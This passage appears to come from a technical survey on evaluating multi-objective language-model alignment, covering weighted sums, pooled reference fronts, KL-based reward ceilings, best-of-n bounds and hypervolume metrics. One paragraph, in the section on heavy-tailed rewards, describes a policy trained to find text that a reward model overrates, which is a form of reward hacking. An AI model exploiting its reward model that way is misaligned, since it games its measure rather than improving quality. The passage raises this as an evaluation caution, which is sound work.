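A developer who wants C's balance can do better by using B for 55% of prompts and D for the rest, which averages 5.7 on helpfulness and 6.3 on harmlessness, higher than C on both. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* proposes the same remedy, choosing at random between models trained on weighted sums. As in the earlier coin-toss example, such mixtures fill every dent in the frontier. A dent in a plot of single networks reflects limits on what one network can represent or on what training found.

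This is a good answer for an evaluator who compares averages. The straight line between two specialists gives a minimum standard, and lines between neighbouring per-preference models give a stricter one.

The mixture is a weaker answer for users because they may get a cautious reply to one question and a permissive reply to the next. The operator also has to keep both models running. C might give a moderately helpful, moderately safe reply every time. If a user cares more about each reply than about the average, C has value that expected rewards don't measure, and a method that reaches C deserves credit for it. To measure that value, the evaluator has to look at how scores are distributed over individual responses.

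### Do specialised methods beat tuned weighted sums?

If dents mattered much in practice, methods designed for several objectives should beat a well-tuned weighted sum. The most careful test comes from supervised learning. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They tried nine weightings with six learning rates each, so one weighted-sum front took 54 models. Then they ran five specialised methods that rebalance the tasks during training, including MGDA, the multiple-gradient method that Sener and Koltun had adapted for deep networks.

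All five specialised methods gave results on the weighted-sum front. In most runs, the task weights they chose barely changed, so the methods behaved much like a fixed weighted sum. For French and Romanian, a weighted sum with weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results for both languages at once. The specialised methods stayed near equal weights and did much worse.

The retest also reversed an earlier result on the 40 face attributes, where Sener and Koltun's version of MGDA had beaten equal weights. After a thorough search over learning rates and regularization, Xin and colleagues got an error of 9.53% for MGDA and 9.23% for the weighted sum. They suspect that many published gains come from under-tuned baselines. To measure how easily this can happen, they tested the common shortcut of trying only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The best result had a standard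 deviation 6 to 7 times as large when they shifted the start of that grid as when they changed the random seed. An oracle score measured with five seeds at one learning rate can therefore have narrow error bars and still change a lot with better tuning.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* is partly a reply to these results. In its narrow linear networks, the point that balances three tasks can lie in a valley where the surfaces of achievable scores meet, which no weighted sum can reach. On a real dataset, specialised methods also found balanced solutions that the weighted sums missed. The two papers are compatible. Weighted sums can miss good trade-offs, particularly when a network is too small for its tasks, but specialised methods found nothing better on the larger benchmarks that Xin and colleagues tested.

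Xin and colleagues left reinforcement learning as an open question, and later tests on language models haven't settled it, because none gives the weighted sum a comparable search. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) criticises fixed weights for poor trade-offs, but finds that MGDA-UB, a variant of MGDA that needs less computation, can train unstably and sometimes does worse than the weighted sum.

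Lu and colleagues make the strongest case for changing the weights during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. One of their methods keeps the user's weights but scales the reward up whenever a new checkpoint extends the front found so far. They compared this method with three fixed weightings under each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms. With half the weight on accuracy, it raised one algorithm's accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0%, cut tokens per answer from 701 to 619, and slightly improved clarity. But it was better on all three objectives in only four of the nine comparisons. The three fixed weightings are also a limited baseline. Under that same algorithm, their accuracies ranged only from 83.2% to 83.7%, so they covered little of the trade-off that the weights are meant to control.

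Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, ran nine existing methods on similar tasks. Four of the methods combine separate gradients for each objective. The results depended heavily on the starting model. They define interference as an objective falling well below its peak while another improves. This happened in 19 of 30 runs on one mathematics benchmark, and 18 of those 19 used a Qwen2.5 model. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the equal-weight sum showed interference. That is weak evidence against weighted sums in general, because equal weights are only one point on a sweep. An optimizer that gives up some accuracy for much shorter answers may also be correctly maximizing the equal-weight sum.

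Their own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when training no longer favours the responses that score well on that objective. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its strongest setting raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight. A fixed weight near 0.74 might have produced the same results, and a sweep like Xin and colleagues' would show whether it does.

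In the same experiments, accuracy under equal weights peaked at about 0.50 early in training and ended at about 0.36. A model that Lu and Jiang trained on accuracy alone lost much less from its peak, so instability explains only part of the fall. The last checkpoint of a per-preference oracle may not be its best. An evaluator should choose the checkpoint with the highest penalized score at the intended weights on validation prompts, not simply the one with the highest accuracy.

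### Pooling what every method found

A *pooled front* consists of the undominated points among the results of all the compared methods. It costs nothing beyond the experiments themselves, and since it doesn't depend on weights, a policy in a dent counts like any other. Evaluators in multi-objective optimization often measure distance to such a reference with the *inverted generational distance* (IGD). For a reference set $R$ and a method's front $A$,

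$$\mathrm{IGD}(A) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\; \min_{a \in A} \lVert r - a \rVert$$

Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from each reference point to the method's nearest point. Lower is better. A method scores well if it has points close to every part of the reference, so IGD measures coverage as well as quality.

When the reference is a pooled front, a method's score depends on which other methods the evaluator included. Suppose method X produces one model, at (3, 3), and method Y produces two, at (5, 1) and (1, 5). None of the three points dominates another, so all three form the reference. X is at distance 0 from its own point and 2.83 from each of Y's, an average of 1.89. Y is at distance 0 from its own two points and 2.83 from X's, an average of 0.94, so Y scores clearly better.

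Now add method Z, with models at (2.9, 3.2), (3.2, 2.9) and (3.1, 3.1). The last of these dominates X's only point, which drops out of the reference. Z's three points and Y's two remain:

| Reference point | Distance from X | Distance from Y |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 2.83 | 0 |
| (1, 5) | 2.83 | 0 |
| (2.9, 3.2) | 0.22 | 2.62 |
| (3.2, 2.9) | 0.22 | 2.62 |
| (3.1, 3.1) | 0.14 | 2.83 |
| Average (IGD) | 1.25 | 1.61 |

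X now beats Y, even though neither method has changed and Z has shown that X's model was not on the frontier. The new ranking is hard to defend. Choosing randomly between Y's two models gives average rewards of exactly (3, 3), so Y already offers the average rewards that X does.

The reversal happens because three of the five reference points now sit in one small region, which gives that region 60% of the weight in the average. If the evaluator keeps only (3.1, 3.1) from the cluster, the scores return to 1.93 for X and 0.94 for Y. The evaluator therefore needs to thin the reference until its points are roughly evenly spaced. This matters most when one method can produce many settings without further training, as merging can, because its results would otherwise dominate the reference.

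A method also benefits directly from contributing points to the reference, because its distance to those points is zero. Y's original lead came entirely from this advantage, since X and Y both score 2.83 when each is measured only against the other's points. An evaluator can check whether the ranking holds by repeating the comparison with each method's points left out of the reference in turn.

Plain distance can also penalize an improvement. The point (4, 4) is better than (3, 3) on both objectives, yet it is 4.47 from a reference point at (6, 0), while (3, 3) is only 4.24 away. Counting only the objectives on which a method falls short fixes this, since (4, 4) then scores 2 and (3, 3) scores 3. It doesn't fix the crowding, because the order of X and Y still reverses when Z is added, with their scores going from 1.33 and 0.67 to 0.91 and 1.18.

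### Luck gets into the pool

An evaluator estimates each score from a limited number of prompts, so every measured point is a little too high or too low. Keeping the undominated points favours the ones that are too high.

If eleven models have identical true scores and independent measurement errors on two objectives, on average about three of them will look undominated, and a plot will show a short trade-off curve between models that don't differ at all. As before, the best of the eleven scores on each objective will be about 1.6 standard errors too high. Pooling six methods with eleven such models each gives 66 points and raises the overestimate to about 2.35 standard errors. With 2,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.5 between prompts, the overestimate is about 0.08 units of reward. Testing every model on the same prompts reduces it, because the models then share part of their error.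 The overestimate is negligible next to a gap of 0.5 between methods, but not next to a gap of 0.05.

The bias makes most methods look further from the reference than they are. It affects the methods that produced the lucky points less, because those points are also part of their own results. The bias grows with the number of settings, checkpoints and seeds. Xin and colleagues describe a similar effect in the face-attribute experiments, where the weighted sum's error was 8.73% on the validation images and 9.23% on the test images. Evaluating often and stopping at the best validation result can artificially improve the validation score, and many published figures look more like validation scores than test scores.

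Splitting the prompts in half removes most of the problem. The evaluator chooses the undominated models on one half, scores them again on the other half, and uses the new scores as the reference. Some of the chosen models will look dominated on the new scores. Removing them for that reason would reintroduce the bias, so the evaluator should keep them or use a third set of prompts to decide which to remove.

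Testing on fresh prompts doesn't correct for a lucky training run, but this doesn't matter for a reference. One good model proves that a trade-off is achievable, however many attempts it took. Ranking methods still requires several runs of each, because a method that produced one good model may not do so again.

### A share of the best known front

Distances depend on the units of the rewards, so some evaluators report a ratio instead. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew proposed one in 2025 for agents that must work in many environments. They divide the hypervolume of the agent's front (the area or volume between the front and a poor reference point) by that of the optimal front in the same environment. When the optimal front is unknown, they train specialist agents on that environment alone and pool these specialists' undominated results.

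In *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026), Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues adapted the ratio to models that write circuit designs with low power use, short delay and small area. Training a separate language model for each of their 45 test problems just to build a reference would be impractical. So for each problem they pooled the circuits from all models and trials, kept the undominated ones, and divided each trial's hypervolume by the pool's.

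Their own method rewards a model for each new circuit that extends the front. After ten rounds of generation, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 32.4%, compared with 19.1% for the same model without this training and 18.0% for one trained on a single combined reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 43.2%, 38.4% and 37.8%.

The comparison between methods is sound, but the percentages understate how well each method performs because they compare a single trial with the combined results of every method and trial. Suppose one method finds (1, 0.5) in its first trial and (0.5, 1) in its second, and every other point in the pool is dominated by one of these. Each trial covers an area of 0.5 and the pool covers 0.75, so the method scores 67% even though it found the whole reference by itself. The percentages can also overstate how close a method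 comes to the true frontier, because better circuits than any in the pool may exist.

Selection bias is a smaller worry in circuit design than in alignment. A design tool estimates each circuit's power, delay and area, and a simulator checks that it works, so the best of many circuits is a design that an engineer could use. A language model's average reward is measured on a sample of prompts, so it includes sampling error.

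When the ratio is averaged over problems, adding a new method to the pool can also reverse the ranking of existing ones. Suppose methods A and B cover areas of 0.6 and 0.4 on one problem and 0.3 and 0.6 on another, and the pool covers 0.6 on both. A averages 75% and B averages 83%. A new method then raises the pool's area on the second problem to 1.0. A's average falls to 65% and B's to 63%, so A now leads, although neither method has changed. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the pool before testing anything new and publishing the pool's points, so that later work can measure against the same reference.

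## Ceilings that can be calculated from the starting model

Specialists, per-preference models and pooled fronts all give scores that some model has reached. The best possible trade-off is at least as good as those scores, but they don't limit how much better it could be. An upper bound has to hold for every policy, including those nobody has trained, so it has to come from a proof. Such a bound exists for policies whose KL divergence from the starting model is known. To calculate it, an evaluator needs only responses sampled from the starting model and their rewards.

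### Deriving the ceiling

The tilting formula came with an identity: any policy's penalized score equals the best possible penalized score minus a KL term. That term is never negative, so leaving it out gives an upper limit. For every policy $\pi$ whose KL divergence from the starting model is at most $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_w] \;\le\; \lambda d + \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_w/\lambda}\right] \qquad \text{for every } \lambda > 0$$

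where $r_w$ is the weighted reward. This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality from probability theory. The number $\lambda$ has nothing to do with how anyone trained the policy. The evaluator can choose any positive value, and the lowest resulting ceiling is the most useful. In the three-response example, with equal weights and $d = 0.296$, four choices give:

| $\lambda$ | Ceiling on the weighted reward |
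|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.672 |
| 0.2 | 0.591 |
| 0.114 | 0.578 |
| 0.05 | 0.607 |

The lowest ceiling, 0.578, is the exact optimum. This holds in general. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that varying $\lambda$ recovers the highest reward achievable at any KL budget. With many prompts, $d$ becomes the average drift, and the evaluator averages the logarithm over prompts. Pooling all the responses before taking the logarithm also gives a valid but looser ceiling.

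A simpler formula is available if the starting model's rewards have light tails, meaning that for some number $\sigma$ and every $\lambda$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{(r_w - \mu)/\lambda}\right] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the starting model's mean reward. The ceiling is then $\mu + \lambda d + \sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, which is lowest at $\lambda = \sigma/\sqrt{2d}$. Substituting that value gives

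$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_w] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2d}$$

Quadrupling the drift can therefore at most double this limit on the gain. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound for any policy, so no algorithm can exceed it. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the optimal policy reaches it.

Rewards within a range of width $R$ always satisfy the condition with $\sigma = R/2$. With equal weights, the three responses score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so $\sigma$ is at most 0.1. The starting mean is 0.52, so the ceiling is 0.52 + 0.1 × √0.592, or about 0.597. This ceiling is 0.019 above the exact optimum, while the ideal point's average of 0.863 is 0.285 above it.

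The $\sigma$ in this formula is not the ordinary standard deviation, which is 0.06 here. Using 0.06 would give 0.566, which a policy can exceed. An evaluator who puts the measured standard deviation of rewards into the formula may therefore get a number that isn't an upper bound.

The ceiling applies to any model, including merged models, blends of several models' predictions and larger networks, as long as the evaluator measures drift from the same starting model with the same sampling settings. Because the ceiling is this general, a single network may be unable to reach it, so a shortfall can reflect limited capacity as well as poor training.

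### From single ceilings to a region

A ceiling $c_w$ for one set of weights says that $w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2 \le c_w$. On a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness, this rules out everything beyond a straight line and leaves a half-plane. Each set of weights gives another line, and every reachable point lies in the intersection of the half-planes. For the three-response example at 0.296 nats, the ceilings are:

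| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Reward range | Square-root ceiling | Lowest ceiling over $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.905 | 0.863 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.712 | 0.693 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.635 | 0.603 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.597 | 0.578 |

The two single-objective ceilings form a rectangle whose outer corner is the ideal point, (0.863, 0.863). The equal-weight ceiling excludes that corner because it limits the sum of the two scores to 1.156. A claimed result of (0.70, 0.50) is impossible at this drift because its scores sum to 1.20, even though it lies inside the rectangle.

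Some points inside the region are still unreachable. For example, the lines for weights of 0.5 and 0.6 on helpfulness meet at about (0.703, 0.454), slightly beyond the frontier. Adding lines for weights between these two excludes more of the unreachable points near that corner. Because policies can be mixed at random, the set of reachable averages is convex, so with enough weights the lines approximate the whole frontier closely.

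Evaluating additional weight settings takes almost no extra compute. The evaluator samples responses from the starting model once and scores each with every reward model. Changing the weights affects only the weighted sum of these scores, so the 1,001 settings of a five-objective grid need no further text generation.

The same samples can also estimate the two objectives separately. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a formula for how much one reward rises when a policy is optimal for another. They use it to study imperfect reward models, but it applies equally well to a weighted sum and its parts. If $\pi^*$ is optimal for $r_w$ at a given $\lambda$, its score on objective $i$ is

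$$J_i(\pi^*) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[r_i\, e^{r_w/\lambda}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_w/\lambda}\right]}$$

for a single prompt. Suppose 1,000 samples contain 450 full answers, 450 refusals and 100 partial answers. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, and $\lambda = 0.129$, each full answer counts 4.71 times as much as a refusal, and each partial answer 10.23 times as much. The reweighted averages are 0.789 for helpfulness and 0.325 for harmlessness, which is the frontier point found earlier by exact calculation. Anyone implementing this should follow the theorem in the paper, because the printed definition of the estimator swaps the two rewards in one term. The slip has no effect when both rewards are the same, but it would give wrong results here.

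### Best-of-n sampling as an inner bound

A ceiling is more useful alongside a score that some policy is known to reach. *Best-of-n sampling* provides such a score without any training. For each prompt, it draws $n$ responses from the starting model, scores them with the weighted reward and returns the highest-scoring one.

Its drift has a simple limit. Rank the starting model's responses by reward, so that a random response has a rank $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ ranks has density $n u^{n-1}$. Its KL divergence from the even distribution is the average of that density's logarithm, which is $\log n$ plus $n-1$ times the average of $\log u$. For the highest rank, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so the divergence is

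$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The best policy within 1.84 nats of the starting model therefore scores at least as well as best-of-16.

This formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many researchers had taken it to be exact. If the starting model has two equally likely responses, the true KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when responses rarely repeat. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error is at most 0.0005 nats at $n = 16$. The formula could be much less accurate on prompts where the starting model often gives the same refusal. Overstating the KL weakens the inner bound but doesn't invalidate it.

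In the three-response example, by the formula, the largest $n$ that fits within the budget of 0.296 nats is 2, and best-of-2 has an equal-weight score of 0.538. The true KL is smaller than the formula's value, so best-of-4 fits, at 0.217 nats, and scores 0.569. Drawing five responses 70% of the time and four otherwise stays within the budget and scores 0.578.

Even an evaluator who knows only the simple square-root ceiling can therefore place the optimum between 0.578 and 0.597. If a trained model with this drift scores 0.55, it is between 0.028 and 0.047 below the best possible score. Measuring from the ideal point would instead give a shortfall of 0.313.

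### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with $n = e^d$ matches the optimal policy's reward as responses get longer, if the model generates each token independently and the reward is the sum of scores for individual tokens. Real language models and reward models satisfy neither condition.

For small $n$, the gap can be large. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of three responses with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n stays clearly below the optimum until $n$ is about 50. At $n = 2$, it raises the mean reward by 0.059, while the optimal policy with the same KL raises it by 0.088. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so much of its drift goes toward making the middle response more likely, even though that response is barely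 better than the worst.

Their alternative, *soft best-of-n*, picks one of the $n$ responses with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, so the size of each reward matters. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's KL divergence from soft best-of-n is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\lambda))/n$. Getting this bound below 0.1 nats takes 14 samples at $\lambda = 0.5$ but about 55,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$. Soft best-of-n therefore gives a tighter inner bound mainly when the drift is small.

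Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the gap on language models. They sampled 10,000 responses per prompt to estimate the limit for two tasks: safe replies to BeaverTails prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model, and summaries of Reddit posts from a 1-billion-parameter model. They also tuned three training algorithms extensively. The largest reward gains within the range of KL they could estimate were:

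| | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

The trained models here are single-objective specialists. On safety, the best of them gained 77% of the estimated limit. Gains across the 13 PPO settings ranged from 0.918 to 2.084, or 33% to 75% of that limit. An evaluator who trained one specialist with one plausible setting could therefore have set the "upper bound" at a third of the estimated limit. Some of these runs may have stopped before using the whole KL range, but the trained models were also well below the limit at every KL tested. The random seed is an unlikely explanation, since results varied little across five seeds on the safety task.

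The near-perfect result for best-of-n deserves more caution. An estimate from 10,000 samples can only reweight those samples, so its KL cannot exceed log 10,000, or 9.21 nats. The safety curve ends at 9.14 nats. Near that end, the estimate puts almost all its weight on the highest-scoring sample. Best-of-10,000 returns that same sample, so the two would agree there even if the true limit were higher. The agreement at moderate KL is better evidence, because 1,000 and 10,000 samples give nearly the same limit over most of the range.

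These experiments optimize one reward at a time. The multi-objective comparisons described earlier use trained references rather than calculated ceilings, although calculating the ceilings would take little extra work. With 200 prompts and 1,000 responses per prompt, an evaluator would need 200,000 responses, each scored by every reward model.

### Rare responses and underestimated ceilings

The exponential average in the ceiling is the same quantity as $Z$, so when $\lambda$ is small, rare high-reward responses dominate it. If the sample misses them, the estimated ceiling is too low. Suppose one response in a million has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. A policy allowed 5 nats of drift could give the good response about 41% of the time. But a sample of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the estimated ceiling is 0.

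Even in less extreme cases, the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10 or 100 samples per prompt, their estimates understated the achievable reward and cut the curve short. The true ceiling is a mathematical limit, so if a trained model beats an estimated ceiling, either the sample was too small or the evaluator measured the model's KL incorrectly.

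When the range of the reward is known, the evaluator can add a safety margin to the ceiling to account for responses the sample missed. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average of bounded values is likely to fall below the true average. With 10,000 samples in the three-response example, it raises the equal-weight ceiling from 0.578 to about 0.583 at 95% confidence. But when $\lambda$ is small, which is when missed responses could matter most, the margin makes the ceiling useless. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.01$, it pushes the ceiling above 0.95 whatever the sample contains.

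The square-root formula doesn't require an estimate of the exponential average, but it becomes loose as drift grows. In the three-response example, it gives ceilings of 0.712 at 1.84 nats and 0.944 at 9 nats, although no response scores above 0.7. A ceiling can be both simple and informative when drift is a few tenths of a nat, but at several nats the evaluator may have to choose between a safe ceiling that rules out very little and a sharper estimate that could be too low.

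### Rewards with heavy tails

Reward models often have no maximum score. If very high scores are not rare enough, the exponential average is infinite for every $\lambda$, and there is no ceiling, however small the drift. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*.

Suppose a response from the starting model has a reward above $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$. A policy could usually copy the starting model but, with a small probability $\epsilon$, give a response with a reward above $t$. Its KL from the starting model is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{t}$, and the rare responses add at least $\epsilon t$ to its average reward. With $t$ = 10,000 and $\epsilon$ = 0.001, the KL is at most 0.1 nats and the rare responses add at least 10. With $t$ = 1,000,000 and $\epsilon$ = 0.0001, the KL is still at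 most 0.1 nats, but the rare responses add at least 100.

Zhang and colleagues restore a finite bound by measuring drift with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of individual responses more heavily than KL does. A simple version for Rényi divergence of order 2, written $D_2$, follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_w] - \mu \;\le\; s\,\sqrt{e^{D_2} - 1}$$

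Here $s$ is the ordinary standard deviation, so the bound requires only that the reward's variance be finite. For the optimal equal-weight policy in the three-response example, the bound is again 0.578. But the evaluator must now estimate $D_2$ for the trained model, and a few responses that the model has made much more probable can dominate that estimate. Best-of-n is safer in this respect. Zhang and colleagues show that its reward grows no faster than a power of $\log n$ for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

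They also report that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, which is encouraging for the simple ceiling. But when they trained a policy to search for token sequences that a reward model overrates, the scores had much heavier tails under a KL penalty. A true ceiling has to cover policies that produce such text, but a sample of the starting model's ordinary responses will almost never contain it. The sample can therefore look light-tailed even when the reward model has serious flaws that training could exploit.

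These ceilings all apply to the reward model's scores. If the reward model were within 0.1 of the true value on every response, adding 0.1 to a ceiling would give a ceiling on true quality, but evaluators rarely have that guarantee. They can at least read the sampled responses that carry the most weight in the exponential average. If those responses are bare refusals or nonsense, the ceiling mostly measures how far a policy could exploit the reward model.

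## Scoring a set of trade-offs without a reference frontier

Specialists, pooled fronts and calculated ceilings all give an evaluator something to measure a method against. Many published comparisons use none of these and compute a score from each method's own results. Such scores can rank methods, but they don't show how far even the best method is from the frontier, and different scores often rank the methods differently.

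Methods X and Y from the pooled-front example show why. X has a single model, which scores (3, 3) on helpfulness and harmlessness whatever weights the user asks for. Y has two models, at (5, 1) and (1, 5), and gives each user the one with the higher reward under that user's weights.

### Hypervolume

To compute *hypervolume*, the evaluator picks a reference point $q$ that is worse than every model on every objective. Each model covers the box between $q$ and its own scores. The hypervolume of a set $A$ is the size of the region that its boxes cover together:

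$$\mathrm{HV}(A) = \mathrm{Volume}\Big(\bigcup_{a \in A} [q, a]\Big)$$

With two objectives, this is an area. If $q$ is (0.5, 0.5), X covers 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Y's two boxes each cover 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 and overlap by 0.25, so Y covers 4.25.

Hypervolume rewards variety as well as high scores, because a second model adds only the area that the first does not cover. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) use it as a training target for this reason in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. Their method, HaM, trains several policies that share most of one network, so that users whose preferences are unknown in advance can choose among them.

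Hypervolume is also consistent with dominance. If, for every model in B, A contains a model that is at least as good on every objective, and the reverse isn't true, then A has the larger hypervolume for any valid $q$.

Hypervolume grows with the number of models, even if the added models are no better than the rest. Suppose a front is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and the reference point $q$ is (0, 0). Eleven evenly spaced models cover an area of 0.450, and twenty cover 0.474. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) evolves a population of 20 ways to combine specialists on the two-objective task, while its rivals get 11 weight settings. If all 20 count towards its hypervolume, the extra points alone could put it a few per cent ahead. Comparing methods at the same number of points removes this advantage.

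### The reference point can decide the ranking

If $q$ moves to (−1, −1), X covers 4 × 4 = 16. Y's boxes cover 12 each and overlap by 4, so Y covers 20 and now scores higher, although no model has changed. If both coordinates of $q$ equal $t$, X's area minus Y's is $4t$, so the ranking flips at $t = 0$. A distant reference point favours extreme models because the side of the box for their weak objective is then long instead of short.

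Recent papers choose the point by different rules:

| Source | Reference point | X and Y under this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | worst score of any method on each objective, minus 10% of the range | $q$ = (0.6, 0.6): X 5.76, Y 3.36 |
| Tan and colleagues | worst score on each objective across all experiments | $q$ = (1, 1): X 4, Y 0 |
| *APEX*, main comparison | the starting model's scores | if $q$ = (−1, −1): X 16, Y 20 |

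Under the second rule, a model with the worst score on any objective covers no area. Y gets zero because each of its models is the worst on some objective. The 10% margin in the first rule avoids this, but the result still depends on which other methods the evaluator includes. If the evaluator adds a poor method with one model at (0, 0), the first rule puts $q$ at (−0.5, −0.5), and Y overtakes X by 14.25 to 12.25. Under the second rule, X and Y then tie at 9. Kong and colleagues scale each reward to run from 0 to 1 and put $q$ at −0.1, which is the same as the first rule if 0 and 1 are the worst and best scores across all the methods.

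The starting model is a more stable reference point, since adding a rival method doesn't move it. But when a method's gain over the starting model is close to zero, a small absolute difference between methods becomes a large ratio. The four objectives in the *APEX* image generation experiment are legible text, human preference, image quality and aesthetics. Each method contributes one model, so its hypervolume is the product of its four gains over the starting model. APEX scores 10.9 times as high as training on fixed equal weights. Much of that factor comes from aesthetics, where APEX gained 0.53 points and fixed weights gained 0.12.

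*APEX* uses a lower reference point, based on early-training scores, to track progress during training. Applying that point to the same two final models reduces the ratio from 10.9 to about 2.3. The change is even larger for a specialist trained only on text. Its text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92, but its aesthetics score fell from 5.39 to 5.32 and its image quality from 4.07 to 4.06, so its hypervolume is zero with the higher reference point. With the lower one, it gets about half the hypervolume of the fixed-weight model. APEX beats fixed weights with either point, but the 10.9 ratio depends as much on the reference point as on the method.

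Changing a reward's units is harmless if $q$ changes with them. For example, *APEX* divides the preference score by 26, which shrinks every hypervolume by the same factor and leaves the ratio at 10.9. A nonlinear change of scale, however, can reverse which model scores higher. Suppose model P scores 1.0 on helpfulness and 4 on humour, model Q scores 1.5 and 2, and the humour scores are log-odds from a classifier. With $q$ at (0, 0), P has the larger hypervolume, 4 to 3. Converting the log-odds to probabilities turns 4, 2 and 0 into 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50, and Q then has the larger hypervolume, 0.57 to 0.48. Both scales rank every response identically for humour, so we cannot tell from the data which one to use.

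### Average weighted reward

Hypervolume does not depend on which weights produced which model. Y's hypervolume would stay the same if users who asked for harmlessness got its helpful model and users who asked for helpfulness got its harmless one.

The *inner product* score catches this mistake. It multiplies each set of weights by the rewards of the model that the method supplies for those weights, and averages over the grid $\mathcal{W}$:

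$$\mathrm{IP} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{W}} s_w, \qquad s_w = \sum_i w_i\, J_i(\pi_w)$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the policy that a user with weights $w$ receives. On the usual eleven weight settings, X averages 3.00 and Y averages 4.09. If its two models were swapped, Y would average 1.91.

Adding an arbitrary constant to a reward raises every method's inner product by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but changing the reward's units can. Suppose method A always scores (2, 1) and method B always scores (1, 1.8). A leads by 1.5 to 1.4. If the second reward model's scores were twice as large, B would lead by 2.3 to 2.0. The ranking by hypervolume would stay the same here, provided $q$ were converted to the new units too.

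The inner product is a weighted sum, so it includes no special reward for trade-offs where the frontier curves inward. Because it is an average, it can also hide poor results for a group of users.

### The worst-served preference and the gap

Lee and colleagues therefore report two more scores. The first is the lowest weighted reward across preferences, $\min_w s_w$. The second is the gap between the highest and lowest weighted rewards, $\max_w s_w - \min_w s_w$, where smaller is supposed to be better.

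X and Y both have a worst case of 3, which Y reaches at equal weights. X has a gap of 0 and Y has a gap of 2, even though Y serves every user at least as well as X does. Scoring by the gap therefore penalizes Y for serving some users better and rewards X for ignoring their preferences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can get a small gap by ignoring the weights, and they interpret the gap alongside the worst case and the plotted front.

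Less obviously, the worst-case score depends on each reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. Moving the zero can change which preference counts as worst and which method ranks higher. Suppose method A earns 1.0 from users who want only helpfulness and 3.0 from users who want only harmlessness, while method B earns 2.0 and 1.5. B has the better worst case, 1.5 to 1.0. If we subtract 1 from every harmlessness score, A has the better worst case, 1.0 to 0.5. Measuring each preference's gain over the starting model removes the arbitrary constant, but the result still depends on the reward models' units.

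MAESTRO has an advantage on the worst-case score because its training concentrates on the weights where the model currently performs worst. That is a legitimate design goal, but it means the score tests whether MAESTRO met a goal that the other methods weren't designed for.

### Spread and agreement with the weights

*Maximum spread* measures how far apart a method's models are. For $M$ objectives, it is

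$$\mathrm{MS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\max_{a \in A} a_i - \min_{a \in A} a_i\Big)^2}$$

X's spread is 0 and Y's is 4. On BeaverTails, Tan and colleagues report a spread of about 1.4 for their method, PLC, and 0.6 for Rewards-in-Context, which is evidence that PLC's weights change its behaviour more.

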